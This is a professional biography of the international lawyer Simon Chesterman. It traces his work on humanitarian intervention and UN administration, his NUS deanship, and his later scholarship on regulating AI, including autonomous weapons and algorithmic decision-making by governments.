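# Simon Chesterman: a professional biography, from international law to AI governance

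## Who is Simon Chesterman, and what did he do before he moved to NUS?

Simon Chesterman, born in Melbourne in 1972, is an Australian scholar of international law who teaches at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and now works largely on the regulation of artificial intelligence. NUS Law's staff profile, *Simon Chesterman*, lists him as David Marshall Professor of Law, Vice Provost for educational innovation and founding dean of the university's honours college. He also edits the *Asian Journal of International Law* and leads on AI governance and policy at the NUS AI Institute. He first became known for his work on when one state may use force against another and who may govern a territory after a war there.

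### Melbourne, Beijing, Amsterdam, Oxford

Chesterman studied arts and law together at the University of Melbourne, where he graduated with first-class honours, won the Supreme Court Prize as the top student and edited the *Melbourne University Law Review*. He also holds a diploma in Chinese from Beijing International Studies University. NUS Law names Amsterdam among the places where he studied, but the only degrees it lists are the two from Melbourne and the Oxford doctorate.

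Chesterman went to Magdalen College, Oxford, for graduate study on a Rhodes Scholarship. He submitted his doctoral thesis in early 2000, and the *Board of Advisors* page of Advisory Singapore, a youth-run careers charity he advises, dates the doctorate to the same year. His supervisor was Ian Brownlie, who published *International Law and the Use of Force by States* in 1963. The book was still in print, after six reprints, when Brownlie (2000) returned to it in *International Law and the Use of Force by States Revisited*. In his acknowledgments, Chesterman calls the book "the leading text" and credits Brownlie with the patience to let a student find his own feet. He also thanks Noam Chomsky and a commander in the United States Navy. The Rhodes trustees paid for trips to Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, both of which figure in the thesis.

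### The UN, two think-tanks and New York University

His first practical jobs concerned the same two places, Rwanda and Yugoslavia. He interned at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which the UN Security Council set up in 1994 to try those responsible for that year's genocide. He also worked in Yugoslavia for the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs, which coordinates emergency relief by UN agencies and charities. Advisory Singapore lists both jobs before his two think-tank posts but gives no dates. He was Director of UN Relations in New York for the International Crisis Group, an independent body that reports on conflicts from the field and presses governments to act on its findings. He was also a Senior Associate at the International Peace Academy, a New York research institute that works closely with the UN on peacekeeping and the settlement of wars.

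Accounts of his time at New York University (NYU) differ slightly. NUS Law lists him as Global Professor and Director of the NYU School of Law Singapore Programme from 2006 to 2011. NYU Law's *Simon Chesterman appointed the new dean of National University of Singapore* (2011) reports that he joined in 2006 as executive director of its Institute for International Law and Justice and head of a joint law degree, and only later helped to launch NYU@NUS, the graduate programme in Singapore that he directed from its start. He therefore held a New York post first, but its start date is less clear. An author's note for one of his novels, on Abbey's *Being Arcadia* page, says he spent six years in New York, three of them teaching at NYU, and has lived in Singapore since 2006. That would mean he was teaching at NYU from about 2003.

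NUS Law and a bookseller's blurb both date the start of his Singapore years to 2006, which leaves almost no room for a New York directorship that began the same year. The blurb alone would be weak evidence against a law school's own announcement. More likely, he worked for NYU in New York from about 2003, perhaps overlapping at first with the Peace Academy, and went to Singapore in 2006. He became dean of NUS Law in January 2012.

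### *Just War or Just Peace?*

Chesterman established himself with *Just War or Just Peace?*, which began as his Oxford thesis. Oxford University Press published it in 2001, and the American Society of International Law gave it a certificate of merit. The book is about humanitarian intervention, which means using force in another state, without that state's consent, to stop grave abuses there. The UN Charter of 1945 bans the use of force between states in Article 2(4) and allows two exceptions, self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. Chesterman (2000) asks whether international law contains a third exception, under which a state or an alliance may act on its own judgement to rescue people from their government. He considers the possible sources of such a right, rejects each in turn, and concludes that no such exception exists.

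He starts with history, because most defenders of the right say that it is older than the Charter. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, allowed sovereigns to wage war to punish crimes against the law of nature, even where they were not the victims. Later writers disagreed, and the nineteenth-century cases that lawyers usually cite (Greece in 1827, Syria in 1860, Cuba in 1898) do not settle the matter. Bhuta (2001), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, a long review essay, notes that the book treats Cuba as the closest to a true example and then points out that the island ended up as an American protectorate. More fundamentally, international law did not generally forbid war before 1945, so nobody needed special permission for humane wars, and Chesterman sees what people later called a right as a gap in the law.

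Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of a state, or "in any other manner" inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Some lawyers read this narrowly. They argue that a rescue mission that takes no land and installs no foreign ruler violates neither territorial integrity nor political independence, and that it serves human rights, which are among the UN's purposes. Chesterman answers from the drafting record. As Bhuta recounts, the American delegate explained in 1945 that the words "or in any other manner" were there to ensure there were no loopholes, so reading them as a loophole contradicts the drafters' purpose.

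A right of rescue might still have developed since 1945 through custom, which in international law requires consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law permits it. The three cases that seem to support such a right best are India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which led to the creation of Bangladesh; Vietnam's removal of Pol Pot from Cambodia in 1978–79; and Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in the same months. All three ended mass killing, but the invading governments relied chiefly on self-defence to justify them. Other states didn't endorse a right of rescue either. The UN General Assembly called on India to withdraw, and Pol Pot's delegate kept his UN seat for more than a decade. This is probably the strongest part of the book, since it tests the right against the cases its defenders would choose themselves.

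He also rejects the idea that a tyrannical or undemocratic government forfeits its sovereignty and with it the protection of Article 2(4). He finds that, in practice, outside powers have used that argument to install compliant governments. He examines two American invasions in this context, those of Grenada (1983) and Panama (1989).

#### Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 over its treatment of the Albanian majority in its province of Kosovo, and the campaign is the book's test case. Chesterman examines the three resolutions on Kosovo that the Security Council passed in 1998. The first imposed an arms embargo, the second found a threat to peace in the region and promised to "consider further action", and the third endorsed agreements that NATO had extracted by threatening air strikes. None authorised force. Russia and China had indicated that they would veto any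 resolution that did, and negotiators cut language authorising force from a draft of the third.

He is most interested in how the governments defended themselves. In the Council debate on the day the bombing began, only Britain and the Netherlands argued that it was a lawful response to a humanitarian catastrophe. Others pointed to Yugoslavia's breaches of the earlier resolutions or spoke of a moral duty. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, only Belgium made a developed legal case that invoked humanitarian intervention, and four of the ten offered no clear legal justification. The German government had already said that Kosovo must not become a precedent. On this reading, Kosovo is poor evidence that a right of humanitarian intervention had come into being, because governments that believed in such a right would hardly have been so reluctant to invoke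 it. In *Legality Versus Legitimacy*, Chesterman (2002) returned to the governments' failure to make these legal arguments and interpreted it as reflecting a view of international law as one policy justification among others.

He thinks the Council had helped to bring this about. During the 1990s it stretched the phrase "threat to the peace" to cover civil wars, refugee crises and the overthrow of elected governments. Because it had no forces of its own, it left the fighting to whichever states were willing. Its authorisations came to look like a formality for plans made elsewhere, and he argues that this made it easy for states to go ahead without them.

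He also objects to the policy. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, had presented the choice as one between doing something and doing nothing. Chesterman replies that the peace terms put to Yugoslavia at Rambouillet included free movement for NATO troops across the whole country and a referendum on Kosovo's independence, and that the eventual settlement dropped both, so some diplomacy was left untried. He adds that there were relatively few refugees before the bombing and that up to 800,000 people fled after it started. That comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because in its resolution of September 1998 the Council had already put the number driven from their homes at more than 230,000, many of them still inside Kosovo and so not strictly refugees.

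#### The "venial sin"

If there is no right, something has to be said about the interventions that other states let pass. Brownlie had compared them to mercy killing: the law keeps its ban, and the courts may go easy on a father who kills his severely disabled child after years of devoted care. Chesterman likes the instinct but doubts the parallel, because leniency at home comes from judges and prosecutors inside a working legal system, and the world has no equivalent. He then distils five conditions from other lawyers' proposals:

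- the abuses are severe and immediate;
- no peaceful alternative remains;
- collective action has failed;
- the force used is limited and likely to do more good than harm;
- the intervening state is more or less disinterested.

No case he studied meets all five criteria. He accepts the list as a guide to political judgement but not as law because, he argues, no legal rule can specify in advance when the law may be broken.

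Chesterman himself argues that a rescue of this kind breaks the law, but that other states may in extreme cases "tolerate the delict" (a delict is a legal wrong). A court might find a breach and impose only a nominal penalty, much as the International Court of Justice did in 1949, when it declared a British minesweeping operation in Albanian waters unlawful but imposed no further penalty. In the book, he calls such a breach a "venial sin", which in Catholic teaching is a lesser, pardonable one. The state that intervenes can hope to be forgiven, but it has still acted unlawfully, and other states cannot cite its action as authority for their own.

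Chesterman argues against granting states a right to intervene, even with safeguards, because the lack of one has never been what held them back. Governments stayed out of Rwanda in 1994 because they did not want to go in, not because they feared breaking the Charter. A right would therefore save few victims and would give states with other motives a ready excuse. These two claims are in some tension. If the legal ban stops no government, it is not obvious why a new permission would lead more of them to intervene. The claims are consistent only if a legal excuse makes war politically easier for a government that already half wants it. That is plausible, but the book gives the idea limited support.

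Nico Krisch, an international lawyer, raised a different objection in *Review essay*, written for the *European Journal of International Law*. Krisch (2002) argued that law "loses much of its weight" if its defenders openly admit that it departs from morality and accept other ways of justifying what it forbids. Chesterman wants to protect the ban by keeping it free of exceptions, but on Krisch's account he may weaken it, because everyone learns that a good enough political reason can justify breaking it. Krisch also thought the book overstated how far the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s had moved outside the UN framework.

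Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations who supported intervention in extreme cases, was more divided. In a paper of December 2000, he had asked whether it was time to restrain the use of the veto in humanitarian emergencies. Reviewing the book for the journal *International Affairs* in 2001, he called it a "tour de force" that exposed the weakness of the legal arguments for unilateral intervention, but he did not accept its conclusion. He argued that if powerful states may admit to breaking the law and carry on, others will conclude that they can treat it just as casually, a worry that Krisch found plausible. Wheeler's article *Legitimating Humanitarian Intervention* (2001) also placed Chesterman close to the Russian position that the crisis in Kosovo had not been grave enough to justify an armed response. Much of their disagreement depends on whether a catastrophe was under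 way in March 1999, since that affects whether "illegal but tolerable" seems too cold a verdict or a generous one.

Bhuta was the friendliest of the three, and he was writing in the law review that Chesterman had edited as a student. He still thought the book left open which illegal wars deserve to be excused. He proposed four tests for deciding this, based partly on Chesterman's own list, and doubted that the Kosovo campaign passed three of them.

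### *You, the People*

Chesterman's next major book, *You, the People: The United Nations, Transitional Administration, and State-Building* (2004), examines what happens after soldiers arrive, when the UN or another outside body temporarily governs a territory. The title plays on the UN Charter's opening words, "We the peoples", and he had already used it in his thesis for the chapter on invasions in the name of democracy. Chesterman described the difficulty as a tension between "the ends of liberal democracy and the means of benevolent autocracy". The foreign administrators are there to teach self-government, but the people they govern did not elect them and cannot vote them out.

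East Timor is the clearest example. Its people voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the territory. An Australian-led force restored order with the Security Council's authority and Indonesia's consent, which is why Chesterman had refused in his thesis to class the operation with Kosovo. In October the Council created a UN administration and gave it all legislative and executive power, including power over the courts. The UN Secretary-General appointed the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello to head it, and he could make law by signing a regulation. Although the East Timorese had just voted to rule themselves, they lived under this administration for more than two and a half years. They first elected an assembly in August 2001 and became independent in May 2002.

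Chesterman argues that the UN should be frank about what it is doing, not that it should have stayed away. International officials liked to speak of local "ownership" of such missions, which he thought both untrue and harmful. If local people had been able to run the territory, the mission would not have been needed, and pretending that they were in charge bred resentment. He thought missions should end in local ownership, and that until then the foreigners who held power should be answerable for how they used it. The book is more practical than his first, and reflects his years at the Peace Academy. It is also less tidy, because Chesterman, who had argued that NATO should not judge its own cause, now had to explain how an unelected administration could rule decently.

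Brian Urquhart, who had helped build UN peacekeeping from inside the Secretariat, praised the book in the *New York Review of Books* in 2004 for its "wit, candor, brevity, and analytical writing of a very high order". His praise carries weight because he was a practitioner, though he was hardly a neutral reader of a book that took the UN's work so seriously. A year later, in a review titled "Misdelivered Message" in the *George Washington International Law Review*, David Marcella recognised the tension Chesterman wanted to bring out but was less satisfied with how the book presented it.

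### The UN textbook

Chesterman later wrote books on private military companies, state surveillance and AI, but he has also kept updating a textbook on the UN, now in its third edition. He wrote the first edition of *Law and Practice of the United Nations*, published in 2008, with David Malone, a Canadian diplomat, and Thomas Franck of NYU. The thesis had quoted Franck among the lawyers who defended the Kosovo bombing as the lesser wrong. Ian Johnstone replaced Franck for the second edition in 2016, and Blanca Montejo replaced Malone for the third in 2026. NUS Law lists twenty chapters in the newest edition, including one each on military enforcement, peace operations, sanctions and emerging technologies.

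## What did he do as dean, vice provost and editor?

Chesterman was vice dean of graduate studies at NUS Law when he was chosen as dean. NYU Law reported that a committee under the provost, the university's chief academic officer, selected him after an international search. He was 39 when he succeeded Tan Cheng Han on 1 January 2012 as the faculty's fourteenth dean. He held the post for eleven years, longer than any of his predecessors.

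### How the deanship ended

He nearly stepped down as dean in mid-2021, after three terms. On 12 March NUS named Hans Tjio, who ran one of the faculty's research centres, as the next dean from July. Tjio withdrew two weeks later for medical reasons, and on 31 March NUS announced that Chesterman would serve a fourth term. The term was to end on 30 June 2023, according to the Singapore news outlet TODAY. NUS also promised a worldwide search for a successor within the first year of the new term, according to Mothership (2021), another local news site.

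On 15 August 2022, NUS (2022) announced that Andrew Simester, a scholar of criminal law, would become dean on 1 January 2023. Chesterman's deanship therefore ended at the end of 2022. Some accounts still give June 2023, which was the plan before NUS changed it. The announcement gave no reason for the early handover. Workload may have contributed, since Advisory Singapore lists Chesterman as dean of law, a vice provost and dean of NUS College at the same time.

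### What changed for students

Chesterman and vice-dean Ng-Loy Wee Loon chaired the faculty's first full curriculum review in ten years, for which the faculty published a discussion paper in November 2012. In the preface, which The Straits Times (2012) quoted, they explained that Singapore's legal sector had grown and opened up, that the country now had a second law school, and that NUS's programmes had become more complex. Their ideas for discussion included making administrative law, the law on challenging government decisions in court, compulsory.

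The new curriculum began with the students who entered in August 2014. Practice Source's *NUS Wants Students To Have A Passion For The Law*, a repost of a Channel NewsAsia report, describes the main changes. The first semester was ungraded to encourage students to explore the subject. First-years took a new module on Singapore's legal system and its regional counterparts, and second-years took one on Islamic law, Chinese law, the law of Southeast Asian countries and transnational law. Second-years also had to do at least 20 hours of pro bono (free) legal work. In its alumni magazine, NUS Law (2017) later announced a new centre for pro bono work.

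The grade-free semester, often listed among Chesterman's reforms, was a university-wide policy. Ong (2014) reported in *NUS takes bold move to curb obsession with grades* that NUS's president, Tan Chorh Chuan, was extending the medical school's existing scheme to other faculties. The law faculty's modernisation also began before Chesterman became dean. In *NUS Law in the Noughties*, his predecessor as dean, Tan (2017), described the decade before 2012 as a time when curriculum and teaching changed significantly and research became far more important, while money was tight.

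The Asian content of the new courses was more likely Chesterman's own cause. In *The Fall and Rise of Legal Education in Singapore*, Chesterman (2017) argued that colonial governments had deliberately held back the teaching of law because lawyers tended to become politicians. He noted that at the time of the Second World War, Britain's Colonial Office territories in Asia and Africa had 66 million people and a single law school, in Malta. The law schools that came later at first imitated the West, and their students routinely read English and Australian cases. He wanted them to read Indonesian and Thai cases too. He also had a practical reason. Asia has no continent-wide body like the European Union to bring its countries' laws closer together, so he thought networks of legal scholars could do some of that work.

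In 2021, late in his time as dean, the faculty began automatically shortlisting applicants from the top 5 per cent of each junior college, a two-year school that prepares Singaporeans for university. In *Letter from the Dean*, Chesterman (2022) announced that this would extend to the top 10 per cent. The measure guaranteed strong students from less famous schools a place at the written test and interview, but gave them no advantage there. He described it as opening the doors "a little wider", which seems accurate. In the same letter he asked alumni to give to a student support fund, so that students with little money could also go on exchange and enter international competitions.

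### Research centres and the money for them

According to NUS, Chesterman and his team brought in the resources for six new research centres and eight named chairs, and he launched the Sheridan Fellows programme for young Singaporean legal scholars. The centres cover Asian legal studies, law and business, banking and finance law, maritime law, legal theory, and technology.

Not all of this was new, since the Centre for Law & Business had opened in 2014 as the successor to an older centre for commercial law, with Tan Cheng Han, the previous dean, as its chairman. On 29 May 2017 the faculty renamed it after E. W. Barker, Singapore's first law minister, who helped to draft the documents for the country's separation from Malaysia in 1965. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, launched it under the new name. According to the centre's *About EWBCLB* page, a gift of S$21 million funded its expansion.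 An anonymous donor and members of the legal profession also paid for bursaries of S$6,000 for students in financial need, at first no more than two a year.

### The centre for technology, robotics, AI and the law

The last of the six was the Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & the Law (TRAIL), which opened on 5 December 2019 at a conference on privacy. NUS (2019) presented it as a future international think-tank on the legal, ethical and policy questions that AI, robotics and data analysis raise. Chesterman was dean when it opened, but Daniel Seng of the law faculty was its first director. One of the two deputies, Chang Ee-Chien, came from the School of Computing. Before the launch, the centre had signed agreements with two research centres in Melbourne and one in Hong Kong.

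Seng reviewed the first year's work in TRAIL's *Year in Review 2020* (2021). Much of it combined law with computer science. For example, he and the computer scientist Reza Shokri examined federated learning, which trains an AI model on many people's data without gathering the data in one place. They argued that models trained this way can still reveal personal information, and that the technique, which its supporters present as a privacy safeguard, is no substitute for strong data protection law.

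In another piece, written at the request of Singapore's Supreme Court, Seng criticised a Court of Appeal ruling on automated cryptocurrency trades made at mistaken prices. The court had held that the mistake did not concern a term of the contract. Seng replied that price was plainly such a term, and that it hardly mattered whether the trading program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same trades.

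The centre also carried out the faculty's first review of how much its courses needed to change as lawyers used more technology, and ran introductory webinars for students. Its first big project was a special issue of the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal*, with twelve papers chosen from 21 proposals. Eight of the twelve were by people attached to the centre, including Chesterman, so the issue is better evidence of how many NUS scholars were working on the subject than of the centre's standing elsewhere.

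Outside links grew later. AppliedHE reported a three-year partnership with Oxford's intellectual property research centre, which began on 1 December 2022, in Chesterman's last month as dean. Intellectual property has remained a large part of the programme. TRAIL now lists a conference on AI governance and liability, a talk show in which technology executives meet lawyers, and a 2025 conference on intellectual property presented by Google, ByteDance and the law firm Baker McKenzie.

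### What the rankings measure

During Chesterman's deanship, NUS Law rose from 22nd in the world in 2013 to 10th in 2021 in the law table published by QS, a British company that ranks universities. It also ranked 8th in the *Times Higher Education* law table for 2022, up from 12th a year earlier.

These tables depend heavily on reputation, and QS does not observe classes or check what students have learned. According to QS's *Subject Tables Methodology* (2011), for its first subject rankings the company asked academics to name up to ten universities in their own country and thirty abroad that they considered excellent for research, other than their own university. It asked employers a similar question about graduates. The law table drew on 569 academics and 637 employers, and a vote from abroad counted twice as much as one from home. QS also counted how often other scholars cited each university's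 papers. For the social sciences and management, the group that includes law, QS now gives 50 per cent of the weight to academic reputation and 30 per cent to employers' opinions, although each subject has its own weights.

A good dean can improve a school's reputation by hiring well and bringing in visitors, so the rise probably owes something to Chesterman, but it is impossible to tell how much. Chesterman himself called the ranking a "crude measure" and attributed part of the general rise of Asian law schools to changes in QS's method. By his figures, NUS climbed nine places between 2011 and 2017, from 24th to 15th, while the University of Hong Kong climbed thirteen and Tsinghua University in Beijing twelve. Places are harder to gain near the top, so NUS did not necessarily do worse, but the region's leading law schools were rising together for reasons that no dean in Singapore was responsible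 for.

### NUS College and the vice provost's post

NUS College is the university's honours college. Its students live on campus and take a common set of courses across disciplines, alongside a degree in one of NUS's faculties. NUS formed it from the University Scholars Programme, an honours programme dating from 2001, and Yale-NUS College, a small liberal arts college NUS had founded with Yale University in 2011. NUS College admitted its first students in 2022.

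The merger caused an outcry when NUS announced it in August 2021. NUS argued that a larger college would open this kind of education to more students. Many students and teachers at Yale-NUS saw the plan as the closure of their college, because it would admit no more students and would shut after its last class graduated in 2025. They objected that nobody had consulted them. Some also feared losing an unusually free place for discussion in a country that restricts political speech. Yale's president made clear that Yale would have preferred to continue.

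The university's leadership made the decision to close Yale-NUS. Chesterman was dean of law at the time, and there is no good evidence that he took part in it. His documented role was as founding dean of the new college, which he had to get running while combining two institutions with different habits, when many of those involved had not wanted the change. NUS later decided to move his old faculty from its Bukit Timah campus into the Yale-NUS buildings in August 2025, The Straits Times reported.

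By August 2022 he was also Vice Provost (Educational Innovation), a post he still holds, overseeing new approaches to teaching across the university. He gave his fullest account of what technology means for teaching in the 2017 essay, before he took the post and before today's chatbots. In it he pointed to a program that an 18-year-old had written to appeal against parking fines, and to eBay's online system, which settled about 60 million disputes a year. He expected law firms to employ fewer lawyers in the strict sense and more technology specialists and project managers.

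Students still needed to analyse a problem and explain the answer, he wrote, and those most at home on social media would have to learn to deal with clients in person. He was more critical of courses built on rote learning and handwritten exams, which he thought had less and less to do with legal practice. The case against handwritten exams has since become more complicated, because a supervised one is now one of the simpler ways to make sure that a chatbot did not write a student's answer. He returned to legal education in a chapter written with three colleagues for *Law and Technology in Singapore* (2025).

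### Editing, learned societies and novels

Chesterman began editing as a student, at the *Melbourne University Law Review*. Since 2011 his main journal has been the *Asian Journal of International Law*, which Cambridge University Press publishes for the Asian Society of International Law. It was founded to give scholars in Asia, and Asian views of international law, a larger place in the field. The case for the journal is closely related to a paradox Chesterman has often written about. Asian states have arguably gained most from a world ordered by international law, yet they are the least likely to join its treaties or have seats in its institutions.

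Sources differ on his title at the journal. An older NUS Law profile, from 2016 or later, lists him as "Executive Editor" at the top and "Editor" in the text. NUS Law's *Meet the Deanery* (2019) and his current profile both use "editor". Because the older page uses both titles, the difference may be stylistic and is weak evidence of a promotion.

His largest edited book on the region is *The Oxford Handbook of International Law in Asia and the Pacific* (2019), which has more than 850 pages. He edited it with Ben Saul and Hisashi Owada, a former president of the International Court of Justice. He also edited *Data Protection Law in Singapore* (2014, second edition 2018) and, with Goh Yihan and Andrew Phang, the second edition of *Law and Technology in Singapore*.

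He was secretary-general of the Asian Society of International Law, which has its secretariat at NUS Law, from 2012 to 2017, and co-president of the Law Schools Global League from 2021 to 2023. On 3 May 2016 he joined the council of the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, as one of twelve new members. The council sets the university's policies and approves its budget, and its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments (NUS, *Law Dean on UN University Council*, 2016).

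He has also published five novels, among them the *Raising Arcadia* trilogy (2016–2018) and *Artifice* (2023).

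## How did an international lawyer come to write about regulating AI?

Chesterman describes his work on AI as a continuation of his earlier work on public authority, meaning power that someone exercises in a community's name and must answer for. He writes that *We, the Robots?* (2021), his main book on AI, builds on his studies of "public authority in times of crisis", which covered humanitarian intervention, the temporary government of territories after wars, the outsourcing of security to private companies, and the powers that intelligence agencies claimed in response to terrorism. He adds that AI may not yet pose a threat on that scale, but that the lessons are already useful.

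That explains how the subjects fit together, but not why he took up AI when he did. He does not explain the timing in either of two interviews from October 2021, when the book was new. Insight MinLaw's *In Conversation with* (2021), from Singapore's law ministry, is mostly about AI in legal practice. In the other, *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in the Indo-Pacific*, Lee asked him about state surveillance, his older subject, and he connected it to AI, though he was not talking about his own career. He said American intelligence had reportedly intercepted a warning on 10 September 2001 and translated it only on the 12th, whereas governments can now analyse such data as it arrives.

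His reasons must therefore be inferred. Singapore was courting AI companies and drafting guidance for them, and his faculty opened its AI centre in 2019. Daniel Seng, the centre's first director, was one of the colleagues who commented on a draft of Chesterman's article on autonomous systems that year. All this made AI a convenient subject for a law dean in Singapore, though it would have been just as convenient for many of his colleagues.

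### From private armies to personal data

Chesterman's route to AI regulation started with private military companies, firms that sell armed guards, training and sometimes combat. He edited *From Mercenaries to Market* (2007) with Chia Lehnardt. According to IILJ (2007), the NYU institute where he had worked, the book's questions include what rules and institutions already govern these companies, how well they work, and what part the market can play. In their introduction, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From Mercenaries to Market*, the editors wrote that acceptance of the industry would depend largely on whether there were ways to hold it to account, and whether people believed in them.

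In 2009 Chesterman and Angelina Fisher edited *Private Security, Public Order*, on how far states may outsource public services. This book has the most direct documented link to AI, because he cites it in *We, the Robots?* to support his claim that states should not hand "inherently governmental functions" to anything beyond their control, "AI or otherwise".

In *One Nation Under Surveillance* (2011), Chesterman turned from contractors to the state and asked what limits a government should observe when it spies on its own citizens for security. He wanted to move the debate from whether governments should collect information to how they may use it. He described the terms of that use as a new social contract, to which citizens would be active parties. David Cole, an American civil liberties lawyer, reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* and found its account of the pressures on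 privacy convincing.

Singapore passed its first general data protection law in 2012, and Chesterman joined the government's Data Protection Advisory Committee in 2013, which brought him into the making of technology policy. The law binds companies and exempts public agencies, so the problem was now how a state should control private holders of data. His edited book *Data Protection Law in Singapore: Privacy and Sovereignty in an Interconnected World* followed in 2014, and the second edition, in 2018, was nearly twice as long. He later drew on it to compare AI with personal data, since Singapore's government openly regulates both in order to attract business.

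His articles on AI appeared in 2020 and 2021. In one, he argued that the law should not, for now, treat AI systems as persons the way it treats companies, because doing so would lump very different technologies together and assumes that machines will come to resemble people. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) argued that states need to take some collective action because harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction and may be impossible to tie to any. His articles on autonomy, speed and opacity supplied material for the first three chapters of the book.

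### What a state may not hand over

The idea that a state must keep some tasks for itself recurs throughout Chesterman's work, so it is a good test of how much his AI book owes to his earlier ones. Chesterman (2009), in *'We Can't Spy … If We Can't Buy!'*, applied it to American intelligence. The director of the CIA had recently confirmed that contractors had probably taken part in waterboarding detainees. According to Global Policy Forum's summary of the article, *We Can't Spy … If We Can't Buy!*, as much as 70 per cent of the American intelligence budget may have gone to contractors, whose work included electronic surveillance and interrogation. Secrecy made it hard to hold them to account. Chesterman used the American government contracting term "inherently governmental" for work that only public officials may do.

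A decade later he extended the idea to machines. In the "Lessons from Mercenaries" section of *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, Chesterman (2019) objects that people treat autonomous weapons as a wholly new problem, although states have spent thirty years trying to control the outsourcing of fighting to mercenaries.

A 1989 treaty tried to ban mercenaries, whom it defined as people motivated to fight "essentially by the desire for private gain". Few states signed, and motive is hard to prove. The historian Geoffrey Best joked that anyone convicted under the treaty should be shot along with his lawyer, since the definition was so easy to escape. The Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross had more success with the 2008 Montreux Document, which focuses on the states that hire contractors. Under it, these states keep their obligations under international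 law and are barred from contracting out certain activities.

Chesterman concludes that the useful question is which functions "cannot be transferred to contractors, machines, or anyone else". His footnote to that sentence cites his own article on intelligence contractors, so he drew the link between contractors and machines himself. The sentence appears almost unchanged in the book, and the South China Morning Post quoted it from there.

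#### Weapons

His main example is killing in war. The American military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics object that programmers cannot foresee every situation, or that a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian or recognise a surrender. Chesterman rejects these objections, treating them as technical problems that engineers may solve. He also takes seriously the argument that machines could obey the laws of war better than people do, since many war crimes come from fatigue, fear or anger.

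It troubles him that no human faces the moral choice and answers for it. He relies on a 2018 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature. He was less hopeful about a treaty. He thought a ban that left out the states with advanced militaries would be "posturing at best", and governments seemed ready to consider, at most, a ban on weapons whose mission nobody could call off once it had begun.

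#### Decisions by algorithm

The same question arises in government offices. From 2015, Australia's Robo-debt programme automatically calculated and collected overpaid welfare. It applied its rules consistently, but the rules left out parts of a complicated law, and about one in five people who received a debt notice should not have. In a 2018 English tax case, a man challenged a penalty because a computer had produced the notice. The judge held that the statute required a decision by "a real 'flesh and blood' officer".

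Chesterman holds governments to a stricter standard than companies. He writes that a company may choose to hire a man because his name is Jared, but the name should not affect the man's claim to benefits. He doubts that having an official approve each automated decision helps, because officials soon start to rubber-stamp them. In the article he accepts automated decisions as long as people's rights are protected, including, in some cases, a right to take the matter to a human being.

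Chesterman is firmer in the book. He writes that a human must take an active part in certain decisions, and that limits on government outsourcing are a "useful analogy". Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of government purchasing, singled out this passage in *Can the robot procure for you?* Chesterman also argues that some public functions are legitimate only if a human carries them out, and that it is not enough for a human to be answerable for the result. Fraser quotes that passage in *The people, not the robots*, a review for *Australian Book Review*.

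The comparison with mercenaries supports state responsibility for AI better than it supports a requirement that humans make certain decisions. The Montreux Document shows that a state can stay responsible for work it gives to others, and the same rule could easily cover machines. But that rule does not require a human to do the work. A contractor is an outsider with its own interests, whereas an army's autonomous weapon belongs to the state, so a rule against outsourcing does not obviously apply to it. Chesterman needs the further premise that people, and not merely the state, must make certain decisions. The comparison does not support this premise, which he takes from ethics in the case of killing and from political theory in the case of public decisions.

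His own account of the history of mercenaries is also awkward for him, because it suggests that views about who may fight have followed technology before and could do so again. Muskets cut the time needed to train a soldier, so numbers came to matter more than skill and conscription became the efficient way to raise an army. Politics and culture then reinforced the change, until relying on mercenaries looked shameful as well as inefficient.

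### How *We, the Robots?* is built

The book is about regulation, which Chesterman defines as public control of an activity. Besides statutes, this includes taxes, subsidies and self-regulation under public supervision. He deals mainly with "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks usually done by people, and identifies three features that make it difficult to control.

One problem Chesterman identifies is speed. Divorce papers in a government office were always public, but few people went to look at them, so the parties had some privacy in practice. Searchable databases removed that protection without any change in the law. Fast computers have had a similar effect on share trading, where the pace can be dangerous even though everyone may be acting lawfully. Regulators can pause trading, but he does not expect that to solve every problem caused by speed.

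Chesterman uses "autonomy" to mean that a system makes decisions without further human input. His article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car should brake hard, but emergency braking had been switched off to avoid erratic driving. The safety driver had most likely been watching a television show. She was formally in charge of the car throughout, but people who are not actively driving rarely stay alert enough to take over in an emergency.

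The last feature is opacity. Some programs are too complex for anyone but experts to follow, and companies keep others secret to protect their business. Both kinds can be explained, if necessary under a court order. But even specialists may be unable to explain some machine-learning systems in a way people can understand. This matters most where the reasons for a decision are as important as the result. A sentencing program might treat offenders fairly as a group, but a defendant can still object if nobody can justify that particular sentence in court.

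Chesterman then separates three concerns about AI that people tend to conflate. Driverless cars chiefly raise the problem of managing risk, and lawmakers can weigh costs against benefits and adjust the rules on liability and insurance. Autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether machines should do certain things at all, however well they do them, and call for fixed prohibitions, or "red lines". When a public body uses an algorithm to decide on someone's rights, the concern is legitimacy, and a correct result may not be enough if no accountable person reached it.

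This is the most useful idea in the book, because the concerns call for different remedies. Better sensors would make a self-driving car more acceptable, but they would not address the objection that no machine should choose whom to kill.

The middle chapters examine tools the law already has: responsibility, legal personality and transparency. The later ones cover new rules, new institutions and the use of AI to regulate AI. China is prominent in the last of these topics. One of Chesterman's examples, recorded in Insight MinLaw, is the Internet Court in Hangzhou, which since late 2019 has let parties to online trade disputes appear before an avatar judge. He worries that such courts treat people as means to an efficient result.

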